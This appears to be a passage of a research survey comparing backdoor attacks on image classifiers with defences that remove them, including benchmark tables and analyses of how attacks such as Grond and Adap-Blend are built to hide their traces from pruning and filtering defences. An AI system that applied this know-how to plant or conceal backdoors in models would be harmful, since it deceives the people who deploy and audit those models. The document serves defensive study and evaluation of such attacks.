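| Blended | 4.7% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 5.0% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| WaNet | 30.9% | 17.1% | 31.3% |
| BppAttack | 49.4% | – | – |

People almost always recognised SIG and Blended, but fine-tuning weakened these two backdoors least at a poisoning rate of 5%. WaNet was much harder to recognise but easier to remove. The BadNets patch was about as easy to see as the Blended overlay and far easier to remove. The table gives no evidence that invisibility protects a backdoor. There could still be a weak relationship, because the table covers few triggers and the two tests used different datasets.

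Automatic measures of image quality also conflict with the benchmark labels. Wu and colleagues class LF as invisible, but found that images with this trigger could differ considerably from clean ones on one such measure, because its designers limited the trigger's frequencies but not its size. Li and colleagues found that their faint square scored better than SSBA on two measures, although they judged the square easy to see on dark backgrounds.

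An invisible trigger mainly helps an attacker when someone can inspect the training data or the inputs. A defender who has only the finished model and clean pictures never sees the trigger, so how it looks makes no direct difference. Consistent with this, Iwahana and colleagues (2025) found that on traffic signs, FT-SAM almost eliminated the WaNet backdoor but left the much more visible Blended trigger working on most pictures.

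## Triggers trained to leave little trace inside the network

Some attackers have tried to hide both the trigger and the trace that the backdoor leaves in the trained model. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend make the network's features for triggered images resemble those for clean images, and Grond keeps the backdoor from concentrating in a few channels. In tests run by its own designers, Grond withstood far more removal methods than the other attacks tested.

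### Mixing triggered and clean features

Some defences assume that a network trained on poisoned data represents triggered pictures differently from clean pictures of the target class. In the running example, cats with the white square would form one group in the features and real airplanes another. A defender with the training data could then find the first group and discard it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed two data-poisoning attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to break this assumption.

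Adap-Blend uses a blended image as its trigger, and Adap-Patch uses several small patches. In both attacks, the attacker gives some of the triggered pictures the target label and leaves the correct labels on the rest. The network can't fit this data by responding to the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with the content of the picture. Because the correct labels weaken the backdoor, the attacker trains with faint or partial triggers and uses the full trigger only on the finished model. WaNet's noise mode also uses correctly labelled pictures, but they carry a different warp from the trigger.

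Qi and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 images that carried the target label. SPECTRE, the strongest of four filters for training data, detected at least 96% of such images for each of six older attacks, but only 6.9% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart, was 0.47 for BadNets, 0.26 for Blended and about 0.1 for the new attacks.

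The disguise weakens the attack. Adap-Blend's attack success rate fell from 89.0% to 56.5% as the number of correctly labelled pictures rose from 0 to 450. The attacks also became much easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 pictures with the target label instead of 150.

These filters need the poisoned training data, which a post-training defender does not have. Whether mixed features also protect the backdoor in a finished model depends on how the removal method finds it.

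### ANP: channels that are sensitive to weight changes

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, built ANP on the effect that BAN later used for detection: slight changes to the weights can activate a backdoor without its trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searched for the values that did the most damage on clean pictures:

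maximise over δ and ξ the loss L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε.

Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model under changes of the same size, and most of their errors were predictions of the target class.

A neuron with little or no output on clean pictures can be very sensitive to changes in its weights and bias. Suppose its weighted inputs add up to 0.50 and its bias is −0.45, so its output is 0.05. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 0.70 − 0.27 = 0.43, more than eight times the original output. If the neuron normally responds to the trigger, the network now behaves as if the trigger were present.

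ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves

minimise over m: αL(mw, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b).

The term with α keeps the model accurate on clean pictures, while the other term selects for masks that keep it stable under the worst changes. Neurons that cause instability receive low masks, and the defender removes those below a threshold. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output, the method changes that step's scale and shift instead, because the rescaling would cancel a change to the weights.

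A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the defender can learn the masks from little data. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Wu and Wang cut the attack success rates of BadNets, Blended and Input-aware to below 1%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points for BadNets and by less than 1.5 for the other two.

ANP did much worse against Blended in several of the later comparisons described above. The pruning threshold may explain part of the difference, because a defender can tune it only by watching clean accuracy.

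### CLP: channels that can amplify their input

Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) needs no images. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a small trigger has to cause a large change somewhere in the network, so some channels must amplify it strongly.

The Lipschitz constant of a channel F is the smallest number K for which

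‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of pictures. It limits how much the channel's output can change when the picture changes by a given amount. The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound, the UCLC. For channel k in layer l it is

UCLC = ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1}),

where w_k holds the channel's own weights and σ(W) is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the factors from the earlier layers, so CLP compares only the channels' own weights. It reshapes each channel's filter into a matrix, calculates how far that matrix can stretch its input, and removes the channel if the result exceeds

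mean + u × standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the layer. If a layer's values average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then u = 3 sets the limit at 1.6.

To check that this finds the right channels, Zheng and colleagues compared each channel's UCLC with its TAC, which they defined as

TAC_k = the average of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x with the trigger)‖ over clean pictures.

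Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate TAC. In a BadNets model, channels with an unusually high TAC mostly also had an unusually high UCLC. On CIFAR-10, CLP cut the attack success rates of BadNets, Blended and WaNet to below 2% and that of Input-aware to 9.9%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over seven attacks. CLP took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

Values of u between 3 and 4 worked for most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. If u is far too low, CLP removes nearly every channel, and the damaged model may assign every picture to the target class. That could explain why CLP failed on the WaNet models of Iwahana and colleagues.

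Iwahana and colleagues also argue that the scores pruning methods use in place of TAC often match it poorly. A channel with a high UCLC could amplify some change to the picture, but the trigger may not cause that change. The channel may instead be important for recognising ships, for example.

### Grond: spreading the backdoor over many channels

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) describes Grond, a training-controlled attack with two main parts that is designed to leave no such prominent channels.

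The trigger is the same faint pattern for every picture. The attacker computes it on a separate clean model so that it already pushes pictures towards the target class, and adds it only to training pictures from that class. The network can therefore learn the backdoor partly from features it needs anyway.

During training, the attacker repeatedly applies a test much like CLP's. Whenever a channel's UCLC is far above the others in its layer, the attacker replaces that channel's weights with the layer's average. The backdoor then persists only if it is spread over many ordinary channels.

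The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%. Fine-Pruning and BTI-DBF used clean data equal to 5% of the training set, CLP used none, and the other methods used 1%.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | Adap-Blend | WaNet | Input-aware | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.7% | 100.0% | 95.5% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
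| ANP | 1.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 94.0% |
| CLP | 49.0% | 0.5% | 99.6% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| RNP | 13.8% | 58.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.0% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 94.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 1.7% | 22.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 80.1% |
| i-BAU | 76.0% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 0.8% | 15.7% | 93.9% |
| FST | 13.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 13.1% | 100% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 99.0% |

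None of the nine removal methods brought Grond's attack success rate below 80%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack still succeeded between 77% and 93% of the time after removal. Xu, Koffas and colleagues did not test SAU or D3, which did well against the older attacks, and they did not measure recovery accuracy.

ANP and CLP nearly eliminated the Blended backdoor but left Adap-Blend working on most pictures, whereas FST and BTI-DBF did the reverse. Min and colleagues designed FST for models whose clean and triggered features overlap, which fits its success against Adap-Blend but does not explain its complete failure against Blended. Making these features overlap seems to change which removal methods work rather than protect the backdoor in general.

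Grond's resistance comes from both its trigger and its training. When Xu, Koffas and colleagues kept the training but used a small picture of a car as the trigger, with changed labels as in BadNets, the attack still succeeded every time after CLP but only 7% to 12% of the time after FT-SAM. On another network, InceptionNeXt, they kept the trigger but left out the limit on channels. FT-SAM then reduced the attack success rate to 2.4%, compared with 92.0% with the limit. CLP failed on that network with or without the limit.

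Xu, Koffas and colleagues also added the channel limit to other attacks and then applied ANP. The limit made BadNets, Blended and Adap-Blend considerably harder to remove but made little difference to WaNet, Input-aware and BppAttack. They suspect that these last three attacks change the picture so little that they need prominent features to work. This is plausible for WaNet's slight warp and BppAttack's coarser colours, but less so for Input-aware, whose patterns are usually visible.

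In a further test, they pruned the channels with the highest true TAC, which a real defender could not know. For ten older attacks, some pruning threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. For Grond, pruning also damaged accuracy, because the channels that respond to its trigger also help classify clean inputs. A better estimate of TAC would therefore help pruning methods against the older attacks, but probably not against Grond.

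### Measuring the traces of ten attacks

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much trace an attack leaves in the pixels, features and parameters. Two members of the team had also helped design Grond. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tested ten attacks, in 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. This report has not yet described three of the attacks. Narcissus is a clean-label attack with an optimised pattern, DFST changes the style of the whole picture, and DFBA edits the weights of a finished model without training data.

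The next table shows some of their measurements for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5% (the rate does not apply to DFBA). Pixel change is the L2 distance between clean and triggered test images. UCLC is the highest value in the network, and TAC is the highest value in the last convolutional layer.

| Model | Attack success | Pixel change | Silhouette score | UCLC | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
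| Clean | – | – | – | 6.1 | – | – |
| BadNets | 100% | 2.8 | 0.51 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 16.2 |
| Blended | 99.8% | 4.9 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 1.4 | 0.38 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 6.8 | 0.25 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 5.0 | 0.23 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| DFST | 100% | 10.8 | 0.52 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 10.0 | 0.49 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
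| Grond | 92.9% | 1.6 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| DFBA | 100% | 3.0 | – | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

Tajalli and colleagues introduced TUP because TAC and UCLC can each mislead on their own. A channel may respond to the trigger but have little influence on the output, or have a strong influence but ignore the trigger. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they calculated

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in a clean model) × UCLC

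and averaged the results. A strong trigger also changes activations in a clean model, and the ratio cancels this part of the change. Averaging has a drawback, however. DFBA places its backdoor in a single channel per layer, so its enormous TAC almost disappears in the average.

The order of the triggers by visibility depends on how pixel distance is measured. The BadNets patch has a smaller L2 distance than the Blended overlay, but its largest change to any single pixel value is 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for Blended and 0.17 for WaNet.

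Models backdoored with BadNets, Blended and WaNet have almost the same UCLC as a clean model. Retraining with another random seed typically changed UCLC by about 17%, or one unit here, so these differences are too small to mean anything. Pruning with CLP could still work because it looks for outliers within each layer, whereas the highest value in the network may come from an ordinary channel in one layer and hide a suspicious channel in another.

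Grond's low UCLC is a more reliable result. It ranged from 3.4 to 4.6 in 15 training runs, while the lowest value among 28 models with the four older attacks was 6.0. It was also below the clean model's value on CIFAR-10, so unusually even channels might themselves reveal the attack. Tajalli and colleagues did not test this, and there was no such gap on Tiny ImageNet.

### Faint triggers and strong responses

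WaNet changes the pixels half as much as BadNets but has almost three times its TAC, a difference well above the roughly 17% variation between seeds. WaNet changes the picture by 1.4 and a channel's output by 10.7, so by the Lipschitz inequality that channel must be able to amplify a pixel change at least 7.5 times. For the BadNets patch, the minimum is 1.4 times.

The result also undercuts an assumption behind the method of Iwahana and colleagues, that a trigger which barely changes the picture must also change the last features only slightly. WaNet is a counterexample, although their method still removed it.

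Across all the attacks, smaller pixel traces went with slightly larger parameter traces. Within datasets, the rank correlation between pixel and parameter measures averaged −0.28, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and 0 no relation. The link is weak and uncertain. When Tajalli and colleagues pooled all the datasets, the correlation was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07 after allowing for dependence between results for the same attack.

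There is stronger evidence that the three kinds of trace are distinct. Measures of the same kind of trace agreed far better than measures of different kinds. BppAttack had the smallest traces in the pixels, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Calling an attack "stealthy" therefore means little without saying where its trace is small.

### Defences succeed against the traces they look for

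Tajalli and colleagues also applied ten defences to the attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and checked whether attacks with smaller traces survived better. They adjusted statistically for the dataset and the original attack success rate, because a backdoor that barely works is easy to defeat however small its trace.

The type of trace most closely linked to a defence's success varied with the defence. It was pixel traces for defences that search for a trigger in the pixels, feature traces for detectors that examine features, and parameter traces for pruning and repair methods. No measure predicted the outcome for all ten defences. The evidence on removal is limited because the analysis used only CLP, FeatureRE and i-BAU as repair methods, while the other seven defences detect backdoors.

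A backdoor that leaves a prominent trace in the network's channels can still survive a defence that doesn't examine them. In tests by Xu, Koffas and colleagues, DFBA left a huge trace there, and Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP all cut its attack success rate to below 10%. But i-BAU and BTI-DBF, which search for changes to the picture, left it at 100%.

TAC may also help explain which backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning. Xu, Koffas and colleagues used the same dataset, poisoning rate and type of network, so their fine-tuning results can be compared with these measurements. Of the nine attacks in both sets of results, those with the highest TAC, apart from DFBA, were WaNet, BppAttack and DFST. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rates of all three to below 4%. BadNets, with a TAC of 3.9, kept a success rate of 44.0%, while Blended and Grond, with lower TACs, kept rates above 90%. If a backdoor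 relies on a few channels that respond very strongly, small changes to the weights may disrupt it.

Narcissus does not fit, since it kept 92.9% despite a TAC of 6.2. Its strong pattern probably changes activations in a clean model too, which would explain why its TUP is among the lowest. But BadNets has a higher TUP than WaNet, although WaNet was much easier to remove, so neither measure predicts the results on its own. The comparison also covers only a few attacks and combines models from separate experiments.

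### Attacks that are quiet because they failed

A model can show little trace of a backdoor because it never learned one. On Imagenette, BppAttack had a TAC of 59.2 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.4 at a rate of 0.3%. At the lower rate, the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time, so the model had barely learned the backdoor.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the 15 combinations whose attack success rate was below 60%. The same attacks still left the smallest traces in the pixels, features and parameters, but only two of Adap-Patch's eight combinations and five of Grond's remained. Raising the cutoff to 80% left one combination for each attack. They retrained both attacks 14 times in those settings to check that the small traces were not due to chance. Adap-Patch's silhouette score stayed at or below 0.20, compared with at least 0.37 for the older attacks, and nearly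 all the runs produced a working backdoor.

Adap-Patch is still hard to implant. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 92.2% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but only 30.1% of the time at 5%, perhaps because the larger number of correctly labelled pictures taught the network to ignore the patches. It failed almost completely on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

The input-aware attack is not among the ten attacks, so there are no comparable figures for the trace it leaves. But Xu, Koffas and colleagues plotted its TAC alongside that of other attacks and found channels that responded much more strongly than in a clean model. ANP and CLP each reduced its attack success rate to 0.7%. This suggests that a trigger can differ in every picture and still depend on channels that a defender can find.

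## How the attacks rank in large benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a new attack or defence and use their own settings. Three groups have run many attacks against many defences under common settings. Two of them found Blended among the hardest backdoors to remove, but they disagree about BadNets. The third group's ranking depends heavily on how well each attack worked before any defence was applied.

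### What each benchmark tested

| | Wu and colleagues (BackdoorBench, 2024) | Dunnett and colleagues (2024) | Abad and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Defences | 16, at several stages | 16, all post-training | 15, at several stages |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
| Networks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
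| Poisoning rates | 0.1% to 10% | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Evaluations | 11,492 | 122,236 | 2,798 |

A benchmark with many evaluations may cover few attacks. Dunnett and colleagues combined eight attacks with three datasets, four networks and three poisoning rates, giving 288 attack scenarios, or 36 per attack. They tested each removal method with three amounts of clean data and ten random samples of each amount, for a total of 122,236 runs. The repeats measure how much the results depend on the defender's sample, but not how much they would change if the attacker trained the model again.

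Only Dunnett and colleagues limited their benchmark to post-training removal. At least six of the defences that Wu and colleagues tested, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, need the poisoned training data. Abad and colleagues tested several defences that filter the data before training or reject suspicious inputs afterwards. Their most useful results for post-training removal are those for NAD and i-BAU.

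The two 2024 benchmarks are not independent of each other either, because Dunnett and colleagues ran their attacks with the BackdoorBench software and its default settings. A trigger that is unusually strong or weak in that software therefore affects both rankings. Both benchmarks also predate some of the methods and attacks described above, such as D3 and Grond, and their rankings cover methods published up to about 2023.

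### BackdoorBench: easy BadNets and stubborn Blended

Wu and colleagues compared every pair of attack and defence they tested by defence effectiveness rating (DER), using a ResNet-18 variant and a poisoning rate of 5%. Most defences scored high against BadNets, and the researchers concluded that most can remove it easily. Most defences scored low on all four datasets against Blended, which also dates from 2017.

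Differences in the attacks' starting strength cannot explain this gap, because defences scored lower against Blended even though the maximum possible DER was higher. On CIFAR-10, BadNets had an attack success rate of 88.7% before any defence, which limits the DER to 0.944. Blended started at 99.6%, which allows a DER of up to 0.998.

In an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that Blended kept DER low under all defences, but they later changed "all" to "most". The later wording fits their CIFAR-10 results better, because ANP reduced Blended's attack success rate from 99.6% to 12.0%, which would give a DER of about 0.90 even if clean accuracy fell by eight points. The earlier version also suggested that Blended works well partly because its pattern is fixed, but that cannot explain the contrast with BadNets, whose patch is fixed too.

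Scores for most defences fell sharply on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes. ANP, for example, did well on the other three datasets but much worse on this one. Comparisons between datasets can be misleading for BadNets because its trigger changes. In the 2022 experiments, its attack success rate fell from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, then recovered on Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues used a larger patch. Blended was the most stable attack across the datasets.

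BadNets can also be easy or fairly hard to remove with the same method, depending on the size of the patch. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues varied the BadNets square from one pixel to 5×5 pixels and applied ANP with its mildest pruning. After removal, the attack success rate was 38.1% for the single pixel, 8.1% for the usual 3×3 square and 5.0% for a 4×4 square. Before removal, the single pixel had been the weakest of these triggers, at 64.6%.

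#### How one setting can reverse a ranking

BackdoorBench runs each defence with the same settings against every attack. Wu and colleagues used the values recommended in the defence's original paper, if there were any. Otherwise they searched for values that roughly reproduced the published results and used those throughout. They argue that extensive tuning would make the comparison less realistic, because a defender cannot know in advance which values to use.

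This policy is reasonable, but which of two attacks looks harder to remove can depend on the chosen value. The next table shows Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at different ANP pruning thresholds. A higher threshold removes more neurons.

| Threshold | BadNets: clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery | Input-aware: clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
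| 0.2 | 86.9% | 8.1% | 83.3% | 90.6% | 2.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.4 | 85.4% | 1.2% | 84.7% | 89.6% | 5.2% | 80.1% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 85.8% | 8.6% | 75.8% |

At an ANP pruning threshold of 0.2, BadNets seems harder to remove than Input-aware, but the order reverses at 0.4 and 0.6. Heavier pruning kept weakening the BadNets backdoor, but it slightly strengthened the Input-aware one and damaged recovery. Perhaps the first neurons that ANP removed from the Input-aware model carried most of the backdoor, and the later ones helped suppress what was left.

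### Sixteen removal methods against eight attacks

Dunnett and colleagues compared newer methods with two simple ones from 2018, Fine-Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning. They took the median attack success rate, loss of clean accuracy and shortfall in recovery over all settings.

No other pruning method improved on Fine-Pruning's medians, though ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD came close. AWN and RNP, which were designed to improve on ANP, did worse than it. Even methods with a low median failed badly in some settings. Fine-Pruning, BNP and CLP all had many results with a high attack success rate.

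Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning. Both had lower and less variable attack success rates and better recovery, but lowered clean accuracy a little more. NAD performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and i-BAU was worse on all three measures. FST slightly lowered attack success and preserved more clean accuracy, but it recovered fewer triggered pictures. Dunnett and colleagues concluded that progress since 2018 had been smaller than most papers claimed.

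#### Results for each attack

Dunnett and colleagues broke these results down by attack for the eight best methods: BNP, CLP, ANP, NPD, FT-SAM, NAD, PBE and SAU. They plotted the results, and the table summarises the patterns they described.

| Attack | Result across the eight methods |
|---|---|
| Blended | One of the two hardest attacks, with a high median and a wide spread. It was an exception to FT-SAM's consistency, and BNP did worse against it than any other method. |
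| SSBA | The other of the two hardest attacks, and an exception for both FT-SAM and SAU. |
| BadNets | Attack success and recovery varied greatly under most methods, but not under FT-SAM and SAU. |
| LF and SIG | Together with BadNets and Blended, they had higher medians than the input-specific attacks under most methods. |
| WaNet | Part of the easier, input-specific group, but an exception to SAU's consistency. |
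| Input-aware | Part of the easier group. |
| BppAttack | Part of the easier group, and BNP did well against it. |

The result for BadNets surprised Dunnett and colleagues, who regard BadNets as the foundational attack. This table excludes their Fine-Pruning and fine-tuning results, so the variation comes from methods that had already done well overall.

WaNet is among SAU's exceptions, which fits SAU's earlier failure against it on Tiny ImageNet. But Dunnett and colleagues found little sign that methods generally do best against the triggers they model. Penalising a mask's total weight, as Neural Cleanse does, gave no significant advantage against patches, although it should favour small ones. Limiting the L2 norm should suit smoother changes such as an overlay, but it did not guarantee success against smooth triggers such as Blended and SSBA.

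The evidence about patches is limited. Of the three methods in the survey that use this kind of penalty, Dunnett and colleagues tested only Neural Cleanse. They ran it only on CIFAR-10 because its search takes longer with more classes. Its detection step also makes the results inconsistent, so a poor average may reflect missed detections rather than an unsuitable penalty.

#### Poor recovery is a separate failure

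Recovery stayed poor even with the best methods. Dunnett and colleagues found that it was often worse than the remaining attack success and the loss of clean accuracy would explain. The models must therefore have assigned many triggered pictures to wrong classes other than the attacker's target.

Dunnett and colleagues saw no substantial improvement here from methods that search for a trigger, even though several of them train the model on altered pictures with the correct labels. For example, SAU's search separated likely triggers from other harmful changes well enough to give consistently low attack success rates, but its recovery varied about as much as that of other methods.

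### Trigger type on small and large tasks

Abad and colleagues asked whether the trigger's importance depends on how difficult the task is. They used BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, which changes the labels of poisoned images and adds to them one pattern that already misleads a clean classifier. They did not test Input-aware.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, the choice among BadNets, Blended and WaNet made little difference. NAD and PDB, a defence that plants its own harmless backdoor during training, reduced the attack success rates of all three to roughly 10% to 18%, with clean accuracy of 92% to 99%. i-BAU reduced WaNet's success rate further but also lowered clean accuracy.

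On CIFAR-100, the trigger type seemed to decide whether a defence worked. The same two defences nearly eliminated attacks with simple triggers, but many defences failed against Narcissus. Two others, AIBD and Metasift, lowered its attack success rate only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace, which works during training, gave the best compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

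On ImageNet-1K, most defences either left the backdoor in place or ruined the classifier, whatever the trigger. Clean accuracy was 0.1% after NAD and about 1% to 2% after i-BAU. Metasift was the exception, with a clean accuracy of about 71% and attack success rates of at most 0.7% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. However, it selects a clean subset of the training data before training, so it cannot help someone who has only the finished model.

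NAD's results on ImageNet-1K also show that the attack success rate can be misleading when a model has collapsed. The average rate was 50% on models that nobody had attacked. A collapsed model may predict the same class for every image, so its attack success rate is 100% if that class is the target and zero otherwise. The average over such runs measures how often that single class was the target, not how much of a backdoor remained.

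#### Attacks that worked only on some datasets

The contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-100 partly reflects which attacks worked on each dataset. The table gives the range of average attack success rates across the four networks before any defence.

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | AdvDoor | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 54–100% | 3–6% | 0.1–0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97–99% | 37–99% | 34–48% | 96–100% | 47–84% |
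| ImageNet-1K | 80–83% | 85–91% | 48–68% | 0–0.1% | 0.2–1.7% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100, so the finding that triggers matter little on MNIST is based on three simple attacks. Narcissus is the main evidence that triggers matter a great deal on CIFAR-100, and defences might have failed against it on MNIST too if it had worked there.

Blended does not stand out in this benchmark as it does in the other two because the attack was often weak before any defence was applied. In the table's CIFAR-100 results, it succeeded only 37% to 51% of the time on the three convolutional networks, but 99% of the time on the fourth network, a vision transformer. Its average starting rate across all four was 59%, compared with 98% for BadNets and 43% for WaNet. A defence that did nothing would therefore leave BadNets with the highest attack success rate and make Blended and WaNet look much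 easier to remove. A fair ranking would compare each trigger's rate before and after the defence, or leave out models in which the attack had barely worked.

### Four attacks under one protocol

The benchmarks' conclusions about BadNets seem to conflict: Wu and colleagues found it easy to remove, while Dunnett and colleagues found it erratic. Experiments from 2025 can help resolve this, because Xu, Koffas and colleagues applied the same nine removal methods to BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-aware when testing Grond. They used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, and every attack had a success rate of at least 97% before removal. The next table gives the success rates after removal.

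| Attack | Average | Median | Highest | Methods that left less than 5% | Methods that left more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 52.1% | 58.0% | 100% | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| BadNets | 31.6% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Input-aware | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.7% | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| WaNet | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Blended has the highest average and median, as expected from both 2024 benchmarks. WaNet and Input-aware are far easier to remove, which agrees with Dunnett and colleagues' result for input-specific attacks.

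The median method removed most of the BadNets backdoor, which would mean a fairly high DER. But the attack success rate after defense ranged from 1.1% to 76.0%, and only two methods brought it below 5%, compared with three for Blended. A defender who needs the backdoor almost completely gone could reasonably consider BadNets less predictable than Blended, although a method picked at random is more likely to leave a working Blended backdoor.

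The nine methods differ from those in the benchmarks, and each figure comes from one set of experiments, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, WaNet and Input-aware are too close to rank. The gap between them and the fixed triggers is much larger, but it could shrink or disappear under other training conditions.

### Does recovery accuracy change the order?

Unlike Xu, Koffas and colleagues, Wu and colleagues measured recovery in their 2022 experiments. The table below averages the results given earlier for ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and ANP on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant.

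| Attack | 10% poisoning: attack success | 10% poisoning: recovery | 5% poisoning: attack success | 5% poisoning: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 79.0% | 13.5% | 81.7% | 12.4% |
| SSBA | 47.3% | 45.3% | 52.9% | 40.8% |
| LF | 45.4% | 47.6% | 77.4% | 19.5% |
| SIG | 27.5% | 41.0% | 78.1% | 11.8% |
| Input-aware | 1.2% | 80.8% | 66.3% | 30.5% |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, SIG is the second-easiest of the five attacks to remove when ranked by attack success rate, but it has the second-lowest recovery accuracy, after Blended. The other four attacks rank in the same order on both measures. At 5%, SIG has the lowest recovery accuracy, slightly below Blended.

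With only five methods, one unusual result can move an average by almost 20 points. Neural Cleanse is the most likely source because its results are all-or-nothing. It did nothing against Blended in these runs. If it had succeeded at the 10% rate, Blended's average attack success rate would have been about 59%, still the highest of the five. Blended's rank is therefore fairly secure, but SSBA and LF could easily change places.

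#### An almost complete reversal

Ranking the attacks by recovery accuracy can change their order much more when a defence damages the model. Wu and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. They took one already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures poisoned. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse with the same settings as for other networks, but did not include WaNet. The table gives each attack success rate with the recovery accuracy in brackets.

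| Attack | No defence: clean accuracy | Attack success | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Attack success | Neural Cleanse: clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.6% | 94.1% (5.7%) | 42.0% | 8.8% (38.6%) | 36.1% | 11.1% (33.6%) |
| Blended | 96.5% | 99.7% (0.3%) | 41.4% | 7.2% (36.3%) | 44.9% | 3.9% (39.4%) |
| SSBA | 96.3% | 97.6% (2.3%) | 45.4% | 7.6% (43.5%) | 46.2% | 8.2% (43.6%) |
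| SIG | 87.0% | 92.6% (7.3%) | 44.5% | 0.8% (25.9%) | 87.0% | 92.6% (7.3%) |
| Input-aware | 92.1% | 96.3% (3.5%) | 89.6% | 25.1% (69.9%) | 43.1% | 7.8% (37.8%) |

Input-aware was the hardest of these backdoors to remove when measured by attack success after fine-tuning, but the easiest when measured by recovery accuracy, with 69.9% of triggered pictures assigned to their true class. It was also the easiest by DER, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.69 for Blended and 0.66 for BadNets.

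The low attack success rates for BadNets and Blended mostly reflect damage to the models. After fine-tuning, the BadNets model misclassified 58% of clean pictures, which left it of little use. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 6% of clean pictures from other classes would be assigned to the target class. The measured attack success rate of 8.8% is only slightly higher, so the trigger may have had little remaining effect.

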